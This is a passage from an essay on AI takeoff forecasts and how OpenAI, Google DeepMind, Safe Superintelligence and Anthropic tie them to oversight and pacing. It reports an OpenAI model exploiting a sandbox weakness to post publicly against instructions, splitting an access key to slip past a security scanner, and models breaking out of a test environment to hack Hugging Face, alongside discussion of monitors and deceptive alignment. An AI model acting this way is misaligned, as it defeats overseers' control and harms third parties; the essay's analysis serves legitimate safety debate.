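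To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The best Claude model they considered was 16 points above one from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI help. A fourfold gain over those 16 points works out to about 9% per point, just over half of what is needed for the loop. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

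This is reassuring only up to a point, because 9% is an average and they believe the effect is growing. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight all of it, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. On the other hand, faster programming isn't the same as faster research, especially if researchers then wait for chips. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, says they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They call the calculation very loose and a first draft.

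The paper also describes ways the loop could speed up for a while and then stall. If training an AI involves two equally costly steps and AI learns to improve only one of them, training will still cost half as much as before even if that step becomes free. AI could also get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term.

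A company might have superhuman AI researchers while the rest of the economy looked fairly normal, as Yudkowsky expected. But those researchers might be unable to run a country or fight a war, so the company wouldn't necessarily have a decisive advantage. This combination would not fit the older forecasts well.

Politics could also slow AI progress. According to the paper, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations matter more if progress still depends on more chips than they would in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

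### The newest readings

The best-known direct measure of speed is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method that March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

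The forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. METR's lower bound for one model's time horizon in May 2026 was 16 hours. Reaching a month of full-time work from there takes about three and a half doublings, which would take ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, fourteen months if it doubles every four months, and nearly two years at the average rate since 2019.

METR also says that its present tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours, so the measure became less useful just as it started to matter for takeoff. A horizon doesn't directly measure how often the AI fails at the other half of the tasks, or how it does on work where success is hard to score. A steady doubling time means fast progress at a constant rate, whereas a software explosion would make doubling times keep getting shorter. The change from 196 to 89 days is a single shortening, and it happened while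 companies were also buying many more chips, so it is weak evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, a September 2026 paper said that some tentative extrapolations of such trends have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. More than twenty researchers wrote it, including academics who have warned about AI for years, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior people at two competing companies, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. By late 2026, then, forecasting a fast takeoff no longer set MIRI apart from the developers.

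Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn about AI safety, would put little weight on any of these trends. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models are not the kind of AI that will surpass people, and he expects a sudden takeoff from a more brain-like kind that nobody has invented yet. On his view, even smooth progress in language models is very weak evidence about what comes next.

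Byrnes's forecast is hard to test before it comes true, and Christiano made the same objection to Yudkowsky's. The models above aren't evidence against it, because Davidson and Houlden estimated r from existing machine learning, and they say that leaving out radical changes of method makes them underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. The continued success of language models is some evidence against Byrnes, since it leaves less for a new kind of AI to do first. It also means that a new kind of AI would arrive in a world that already had many capable systems, as Christiano expected.

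### How far ahead the leader is

In 2021, Yudkowsky guessed a lead of three months to two years. Recent leads have been near or below the short end of that range. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the top model between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks between them. Some of these changes may be companies overtaking their own earlier models, so the leading company may change less often than the leading model. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years.

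These figures fit Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's from 2001, in which the first project has no rival. They also fit Hanson's prediction that others would soon have whatever the leaders had. However, they come from a period when people still did most of the research, and a lead of the same length could mean something very different later.

The lead formula from the discussion of Bostrom gives the leader's capability as 2^(L/T) times its rival's, where L is the lead and T is the doubling time. If the lead is four months and capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable, which is a good commercial position but little more. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to almost nine doublings, and the leader is about 400 times as capable.

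Two weeks is a plausible assumption, since Davidson and Houlden's median starts with software doubling every eleven days. In their units, a factor of 400 is like having 400 times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips. That would be a huge advantage in research, though as with Bostrom's model, it wouldn't translate directly into power over the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power.

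Like the earlier table, this calculation assumes the rival speeds up only when its own AI can do the research. The real lead could also be longer than the gap between public release dates, because a company whose AI had just learned to do AI research would have a good reason to keep it in-house. Eth and Davidson think governments would therefore need to monitor the systems companies use internally. Until somebody does, the public record of leads isn't enough to tell whether any company is about to get far ahead.

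Leads have been short when measured in months, which makes a multipolar world look more likely than it did to the Singularity Institute. But a software explosion would make each month of lead worth more, so someone who forecasts one could still expect a single winner.

### What surveys have asked

Most of these forecasts come from a small group of people who read one another's work. Surveys reach more people, but their questions cover takeoff only indirectly.

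Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and to say how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. One scenario was a single superintelligent AI of the kind that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. Others included people gradually losing influence, war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their answers. Even in 2021, then, the field did not agree that a single AI would suddenly take over. But respondents were asked only about the causes of a catastrophe, and someone might think a sudden takeoff likely and still expect it to go well.

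AI Impacts came closer to asking about speed in its 2022 survey of 738 researchers who had published at major machine learning conferences. It asked them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. By that measure, most of these researchers thought a takeoff of two years or less unlikely, though not absurd. They answered before ChatGPT was released, and the question measures from a late starting point, because AI may speed up its own development well before it can do every job.

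In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with a good forecasting record, when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that outdoes 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are far later than any in the *AI 2027* scenario, but they concern when takeoff starts rather than how fast it is, so a person could expect AGI in 2050 and superintelligence a week later.

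Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective computing power for AI would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective computing power combines the number of chips with how efficiently software uses them, so this is close to what Davidson and Houlden were modelling. Their 60% isn't directly comparable with these forecasts, because it assumes that AI has already taken over the research.

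None of these surveys asked the same people both how fast they expected takeoff to be and whether they would want the first very powerful AI to be a sovereign or to accept correction. Asking both would test the simple explanation directly, by showing whether people who expect a sudden takeoff choose a sovereign more often. Without those answers, the evidence has to come from what particular people and companies have written and done.

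## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence: expecting gradual arrival

OpenAI's early 2025 web page *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI now expected the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it said this new forecast had changed how it works on safety.

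### What OpenAI derived from its forecast

OpenAI reasoned that if AGI arrives in one jump, developers can only practise for it, by treating today's weak systems as though they were much more dangerous. Its example was GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared people would misuse it.

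If AGI arrives as a series of systems, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by studying the current one. OpenAI's approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a model, watch what people do with it, and use what it learns to improve the next. Releasing models in small steps should also give society time to adapt. On this view, the company wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company thought people in the field had disagreed about the release of ChatGPT because some expected a sudden jump to AGI and saw the release as bad for safety, while others expected a series of systems and saw a chance to learn.

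This argument explicitly bases a policy on a forecast, but the policy is about when to release a model and doesn't cover whether the model should accept correction. OpenAI listed human control as a separate principle. It wanted people to be able to step in and deactivate AI systems even if those systems could copy themselves or change their own objectives, because it thought society should set the limits on what AI may do and AI should promote democratic ideals. Neither reason depends on AGI arriving gradually, so a company that expected a sudden jump could want an off switch just as much.

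OpenAI's forecast gives it more reason to think that human control will work because, as Christiano argues, engineers can apply what they learn from one system to a similar successor. However, OpenAI warned that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

The company planned to teach its models human values and the intentions behind instructions, not just obedience, because written rules can't cover every case and a model could exploit mistakes in human feedback.

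### How the view developed

OpenAI was learning from releases well before 2025. In June 2020, it began giving outside developers and researchers access to its models through an online interface. About two years later, it reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. For example, people often misused the models in ways other than those it had feared most.

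In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI described the first AGI as a point on a continuum. It wanted to release less powerful systems first, so that people would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". This concern is close to Yudkowsky's worry about a single critical try, but OpenAI thought developers could avoid it.

In 2023 OpenAI largely hoped for a gradual transition, which it wrote would be better than a sudden one, and it considered a slower takeoff easier to make safe. But it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly, because AI might speed up its own development, so it thought AGI projects might need to slow down together at critical points. In a footnote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured reaching AGI early if the last stretch could then be gradual. He thought reaching it early would leave fewer idle chips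 to fuel a sudden jump and make it easier for developers to cooperate.

By 2025 OpenAI was presenting gradual progress as a fact about AI and as a reason to keep releasing models. Releasing models in small steps gives a company only limited influence over whether the technology itself advances in small steps.

In the 2023 essay, OpenAI also gave a reason for human control unrelated to speed, which is that humanity should determine its own future. It wanted individual users to have a lot of discretion within very wide limits, and hoped the world's institutions would eventually agree on those limits. It also worried about who would give the instructions, and wrote that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm.

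### Whether the old forecast explains GPT-2

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, disputed the company's account of the release. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage objected that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He considered this entirely consistent with iterative deployment, and said that none of the caution rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

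If Brundage is right, OpenAI was already deploying iteratively before it adopted the forecast that supposedly led it to do so. The order of events supports him, since the company first showed a demonstration version to selected journalists, then released part of the model, and released all of it months later. Some of his colleagues may have been more worried about a sudden jump than he was, but the change in forecast still explains less about OpenAI's conduct than the company's own account implies.

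OpenAI seems to have corrected part of its account of GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version saying the company "didn't release" the model and treated it with "disproportionate" caution. OpenAI's page now reads "initially didn't release" and "outsized", but still attributes the caution to the old forecast.

Brundage was more concerned that if OpenAI treats its past caution as a mistake, it may in future demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on people's concerns. Mowshowitz agreed that the fears about GPT-2 look silly, but only in hindsight. The reason to release a model in stages is to find out whether such fears are justified while the developer can still switch it off. He supported iterative deployment as long as developers also use it to work out when to stop.

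Mowshowitz also pointed out that ChatGPT's release mattered mostly because it set off a surge of interest and investment in AI. That effect has little to do with whether progress is continuous. A company could therefore be right to expect a series of systems, learn a lot from each release, and still increase the overall danger by encouraging others to race.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

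### What "continuous" leaves open

On 31 March 2025, a MIRI author replied to OpenAI in a personal capacity in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The reply's first complaint was that OpenAI seemed to confuse "continuous" with "slow". OpenAI also expected the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. People may be able to predict a continuous trend without being able to cope with where it leads.

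For example, if five centuries of change took five years, a regulator that once had ten years to respond to a new technology would have about five weeks. OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would *start* within a few years, so the reply assumes a faster pace than the company committed to. But OpenAI gave no other pace, and one of its main reasons for iterative deployment, that society needs time to adapt, depends on how fast the change happens.

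The reply also objected that OpenAI treated the limits of theory as a reason to build and test more systems. The author argued that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, the same uncertainty is a reason to wait. Altman had once been less confident about control. The reply quotes a 2015 blog post in which he considered measures such as keeping AI development on computers without a network connection and requiring a person to approve each round of self-improvement, but was not very optimistic that they would prevent anything except accidental errors.

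The author's most serious objection was that OpenAI had no solution to alignment and was counting on future AI to help find one, an approach OpenAI admitted was unproven. As in Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, a lot depends on whether AI can solve alignment before it can cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of capability are. Gradual progress doesn't change which level AI reaches first. It would help developers stop between the two, but only if they could tell how capable their AI was.

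### Failures that earlier tests missed

In 2026 OpenAI's staff began using a model that could work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes some of what went wrong. In one test the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on the public website GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment in which it was running, and then posted to GitHub.

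In another case, the model tried to retrieve solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a digital access key, so the model split the key in two and reassembled it while the program ran. It openly described this as a way to get around the scanner.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish and can pause it. After restoring limited access, the company reported several weeks without serious evasion of the safeguards. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

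That reading is reasonable, since the failures were minor and OpenAI learned from them before giving more people access. But the lessons came from a small internal trial, which someone who expected a sudden jump might also recommend. It is hard to say what result would have counted against the company's view, because good behaviour in the trial could have supported it too.

Learning from failures also means letting some happen. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six later record entries cited it. This did no harm because the method only sped up the training of a small model. If the model had published something dangerous, withdrawing the post would not have been enough.

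In the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Besides the Hugging Face incident, it had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities.

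OpenAI now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also extended its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. When the monitoring system raises a top-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

In its 2025 account, OpenAI expected to learn how to make the next system safe largely by releasing the current one. By August 2026 it was dealing with dangers that appeared during training and testing, before any release. Holding back a model because of what it might do resembles OpenAI's caution with GPT-2, which the company had attributed to its old forecast. OpenAI had left room for holding models back in 2023, when it wrote that it would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

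However, OpenAI did not go back to predicting a single jump. Its July post restated the case for iterative deployment, and its August statement said capabilities were accelerating rapidly, which does not imply a single jump. In August it also still described alignment as making AI behave as intended and respond to human oversight. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman saw "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. OpenAI responded to signs that its models might evade control by tightening its control over them.

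### What Google DeepMind's plan needs

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI's general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. They assume nothing about how long this progress takes in calendar time. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and that AI which automates research could then set off a runaway feedback loop, so they intend the plan to work even if takeoff is fast.

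The plan can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. For example, if a model suddenly got much better at one kind of hacking, the researchers would expect its other weaknesses to prevent it from carrying out a complicated attack. They could also make a special effort to deal with the new skill, but they could not do this every week or for every skill at once.

Some of their evidence comes from broad collections of tests, on which researchers have predicted scores to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Individual skills are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance to more than 90%. In the two they describe, developers had increased the computing power used for training roughly tenfold or more.

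An error of 20 points is large if a safety plan depends on knowing what the next model can do. These tests also measure what a model can do, not how it will behave. OpenAI's long-running model was alarming partly because it kept trying where earlier models had stopped, and scores could have risen smoothly from one model to the next while that habit appeared suddenly.

Google DeepMind's plan relies heavily on AI improving without large jumps. Its researchers intend to test their methods on each generation of AI and correct mistaken assumptions before the next. They also plan to prepare only for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and to leave more powerful systems for later. If they see models getting better at escaping from computers, they can strengthen the sandbox before a model can copy itself out. A large jump in capabilities could make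 the test results irrelevant and leave them with a sandbox built for a much weaker system.

A sudden jump in capability would also affect Shah and colleagues' proposal to have AI help people judge the work of other AI, because the helper might be far less capable than the system it was checking. Restricting what a model can access would still be worthwhile, but it would require much wider safety margins. Shah and colleagues accept that an extreme jump would make adequate protection impractical.

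Even when progress is continuous, so that each generation of AI resembles the last, it can be too fast for people to keep up. Suppose a new generation takes a year to develop and a safety review takes three months. If AI makes development ten times as fast, a new generation arrives about every five weeks. If AI speeds up the review equally, the review takes nine days and there is no backlog. But if people still need three months, two more generations will arrive before they finish. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI eventually to do most of the intellectual work on safety, while people check the results.

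Like OpenAI, Shah and colleagues do not derive human control from their forecast of continuous progress. They define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, so they judge the AI by what its developer wants from the start. They leave goal drift and the new dangers of superintelligence to future work, so their plan covers the next few generations of AI and does not settle what should govern the world in the long run.

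### Sutskever's move towards gradual release

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He took part in Altman's brief removal as chief executive and then left to found Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The company planned to take a "straight shot", building superintelligence directly instead of first selling a series of weaker systems.

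When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in that interview whether this was still the plan, he answered "maybe". He saw a lot of merit in keeping researchers away from commercial competition, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he gave two reasons he might change the plan. Superintelligence could turn out to be a long way off, and he saw great value in having the best AI out in the world where people can see it. He said even a straight shot would include gradual release, so the question was what to release first.

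Sutskever said he had changed his mind over the previous year and now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, though he said only that this might affect his company's plans. OpenAI wanted to release models mainly to discover their faults and give society time to adapt, whereas Sutskever stressed that people, including most of those who work on AI, cannot imagine how powerful AI will become. He predicted that once AI feels powerful, companies will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will cooperate, and governments and the public will want to act.

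He thought companies should aspire to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", and did not conclude that it should be obedient. He saw a case that this would be easier than making an AI care about human life alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He suggested that people use the same parts of the brain to understand others as to understand themselves, and that this may be where their empathy for animals comes from. He admitted that some would think this empathy too weak to be encouraging.

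Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI that cares about all sentient life might give humans very little weight. Sutskever accepted that caring for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but thought companies should have it on a short list of ideas. He also thought capping the power of the most powerful superintelligence would help a great deal, though he was not sure how to do it. A sufficiently powerful system that single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal could produce results people would not like.

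This makes his target closer to a sovereign than OpenAI's, but not clearly a sovereign. An AI could care about sentient life and still let people retrain it, and he wanted some restraint on the most powerful systems. He proposed giving the AI concern for others but left open how much authority people would keep over it.

According to the simple explanation, Sutskever should have wanted an obedient AI. He thought several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time. He also thought a system that could learn as well as a person, and so surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away. He expected companies to specialise, with one AI excellent at litigation and another at some other complicated business. Patel suggested that the first company with a system that learned as well as a person could have copies of it learn every job at once. Sutskever called this a valid argument but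 had a strong intuition that it wouldn't happen.

He hoped that things would go well for quite some time if the first several of these systems cared about people or sentient life. For the longer run, he considered giving everyone an AI that does their bidding. It might earn money for its owner, represent her interests in politics, and send her a short report, to which she replies "Great, keep it up". He thought this would leave people in a precarious position, because they would no longer take part in their own affairs. His alternative was for people to become partly AI, through implants that let them understand whatever their AI understands, but he said he didn't like that solution either.

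## Anthropic: expecting fast progress and still asking for correctability

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has expected since at least 2023 that AI would speed up AI research. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this was starting to happen. Anthropic has nonetheless kept asking for systems that people can inspect and correct, and lately for more time to do so. This makes it a harder case than OpenAI or Google DeepMind for the simple explanation that forecasts of a fast takeoff lead people to want a sovereign.

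### The forecast of 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the possible impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and suggests this impact could begin within a decade. The forecast was based on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Anthropic expected the computing power used for the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold in five years, compared with about 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Many of its staff felt that a jump this large could bring human-level performance on most tasks, but the company said only that the chance of this happening within ten years was more than 10%.

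It also thought that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". It already saw the beginnings of this in programs that wrote code for researchers and in Constitutional AI, a training method that replaces some human feedback with feedback from an AI. Anthropic would have liked the transition to take centuries, but thought it had to prepare for the fast one it expected.

Anthropic didn't expect progress to be entirely smooth. Larger models improved predictably on the whole, but they also differed from smaller ones in sudden, unforeseen ways. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for doing safety research on the most powerful models it could build. Critics see that conclusion as convenient for a company that sells such models.

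### Why good behaviour is not enough

Anthropic explained the alignment problem by comparing it to chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If an AI becomes much more competent than the people checking it, they may likewise be unable to tell that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

Tests don't fully solve this. Anthropic thought that if a model behaved well even when researchers deliberately tempted it to misbehave, this could mean that alignment had turned out to be easy, or that the model had learned to appear aligned, which would be among the worst cases. An AI that had advised a health ministry flawlessly through three outbreaks would look the same either way. The company hoped to tell the two cases apart through interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing. It considered this very difficult, but thought it would be nearly impossible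 by other methods.

Anthropic was fairly hopeful about teaching an AI what people value. Language models pick up a lot about human values from their training text, and Anthropic expected larger models to learn them more easily. Yudkowsky had ruled out building a sovereign on the first attempt partly because he thought human values were too complicated to convey. Anthropic worried more that a model might understand those values but not act on them, and that nobody would know.

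Anthropic also had a practical reason for wanting correctability. Making models "more honest and corrigible", in its words, would let them help with alignment research. It thought people would eventually need AI to help supervise AI, because people could be fooled or run out of time. This is close to Christiano's plan, although Anthropic expected faster progress than he did.

In the 2023 argument, speed matters mainly because it creates bad conditions. Rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy AI they have no good reason to trust. It could also disrupt jobs and the balance of power just when developers most need to be careful.

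Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment is. It planned for cases in which existing methods nearly suffice, cases that need a great deal of work, and cases in which nobody can control an AI more capable than people. In the last case, it wanted to gather the evidence and help persuade the world to stop. A hopeless situation might look promising until very late, so the company thought it should act as if it could be in one until it had enough evidence otherwise.

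All this explains why people should keep control of AI development, but not what a model should do when it thinks its overseers are wrong. Anthropic addresses this in the constitution it has published for Claude. A company could accept all the forecasts described here and still answer the question in several ways.

### AI that builds its successor

By June 2026 Anthropic had much more evidence of the feedback it had predicted. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model has to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs got 52 times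 faster.

Claude was less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

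To test whether AI can help with its own alignment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The strong model does worse when it learns from a weak supervisor than when it learns from correct answers, and the aim is to close that gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment gives some support to Ngo's hope that AI could do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous, though success was unusually easy to measure in this case.

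Anthropic then considered three possibilities for what might come next. Progress could stall, which the company thought unlikely. AI could do most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results, which it thought the evidence pointed to. Or AI could take over the work completely and design its own successors, with the supply of computing power setting the pace. Anthropic called this last possibility recursive self-improvement and said it was neither inevitable nor happening yet.

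It was least certain about alignment in that last case. The models might solve alignment themselves, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But today's rare failures might also compound as each model builds the next. Suppose a model acts against its developers' wishes in one decision out of 10,000, and the rate doubles with every generation. After ten generations, the rate is about one in ten. People would have ten years to notice the trend if each generation took a year, but only ten months if each took a month. Speed matters here only because people need time to detect the fault. With a reliable way to inspect each model's values, they could catch it in the first generation.

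Anthropic expected people to keep working on oversight and verification even with full automation of research. It expected AI to do far more of the research by itself, but worried that people might be unable to build and check the tools for telling whether the AI's values were getting better or worse.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own AI research. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked fully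 autonomously.

The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from its own work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It measures who does the work, so it gives little evidence of how much faster the work goes. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's earlier evidence of faster work, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey in the report was weak evidence, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

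About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked each action before it happened, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 actions, about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

People looked at about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or roughly one in 2,000. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it makes human oversight depend on software choosing the right ones. The low rate of blocked actions is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Raj reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of people's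 time without needing much computing power.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for two reasons that developers should improve models' capabilities more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that this progress could become too fast for people to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

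In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from studying the models, so even one or two extra years to check what they are like could greatly reduce the danger.

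He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one, and regulators could extend the wait. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away (quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Anthropic*, 2026). Yudkowsky had used the first reactor to explain why a self-improving AI could suddenly take off. Amodei saw much the same danger, but thought people could still control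 the rate of self-improvement.

How much the wait would slow progress depends on its length. If training a model takes 30 days and nothing else causes a delay, twelve generations fit into a year. A 90-day wait after each would reduce that to three, and the 14-day wait Anthropic said it would try would reduce it to eight. The company could presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so research would continue, though with less help from the newest system.

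Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In June it had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that one company stopping alone would achieve much less. By November it was delaying some of its own work without such an agreement.

### Too little control, or too much for one company

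Some critics think slowing down is far too weak a response. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expected the most dangerous advances to remain possible under Amodei's proposals. Democratic congressman Greg Casar wanted to ban any AI too powerful for humans to control, and had written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. If nobody can correct a superintelligence, waiting 90 days before building one delays the danger without reducing it.

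In the essay they were criticising, Amodei had already rejected a halt as neither feasible nor desirable. He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thought the benefits were great, and he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development wasn't possible. Casar and Amodei therefore differ mainly over whether control is possible, as do MIRI and the companies.

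In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) raised the opposite concern, that Amodei already had too much power. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument was about the pace of development, but it also applies to correctability, for the reason Bostrom gave about obedient genies. Correctability protects against a faulty machine by giving more power to its operator, which here would be a single company.

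Outside evaluators are a partial answer, because under the September proposal they could check a company's conduct and report their findings, but the company would still decide how to respond. In November Amodei proposed that governments be able to block models that fail independent tests. He had also written that society must have a say in how people use AI, a reason for human control that would apply even if every model had excellent values. A government could abuse the power to block models, and Anthropic listed surveillance of whole populations among the things that highly automated organisations could do.

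### Speed or verification

If takeoff were just as fast but people could inspect an AI's values, most of Anthropic's argument for close supervision would no longer apply. People could see what a more capable AI was planning, tell an honest model from one that was pretending, and find faults in one generation of models before building the next. The danger of misuse would remain, as would the claim that society should decide how people use AI.

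Nearly all of the argument for correctability would still hold if takeoff were slow but nobody could inspect the AI's values. People would have longer to work on the problem, but a model that hid its goals could go on hiding them. The main reason Anthropic wants people to keep control is therefore that they can't check the AI's values, though it wants to slow down because it expects fast progress.

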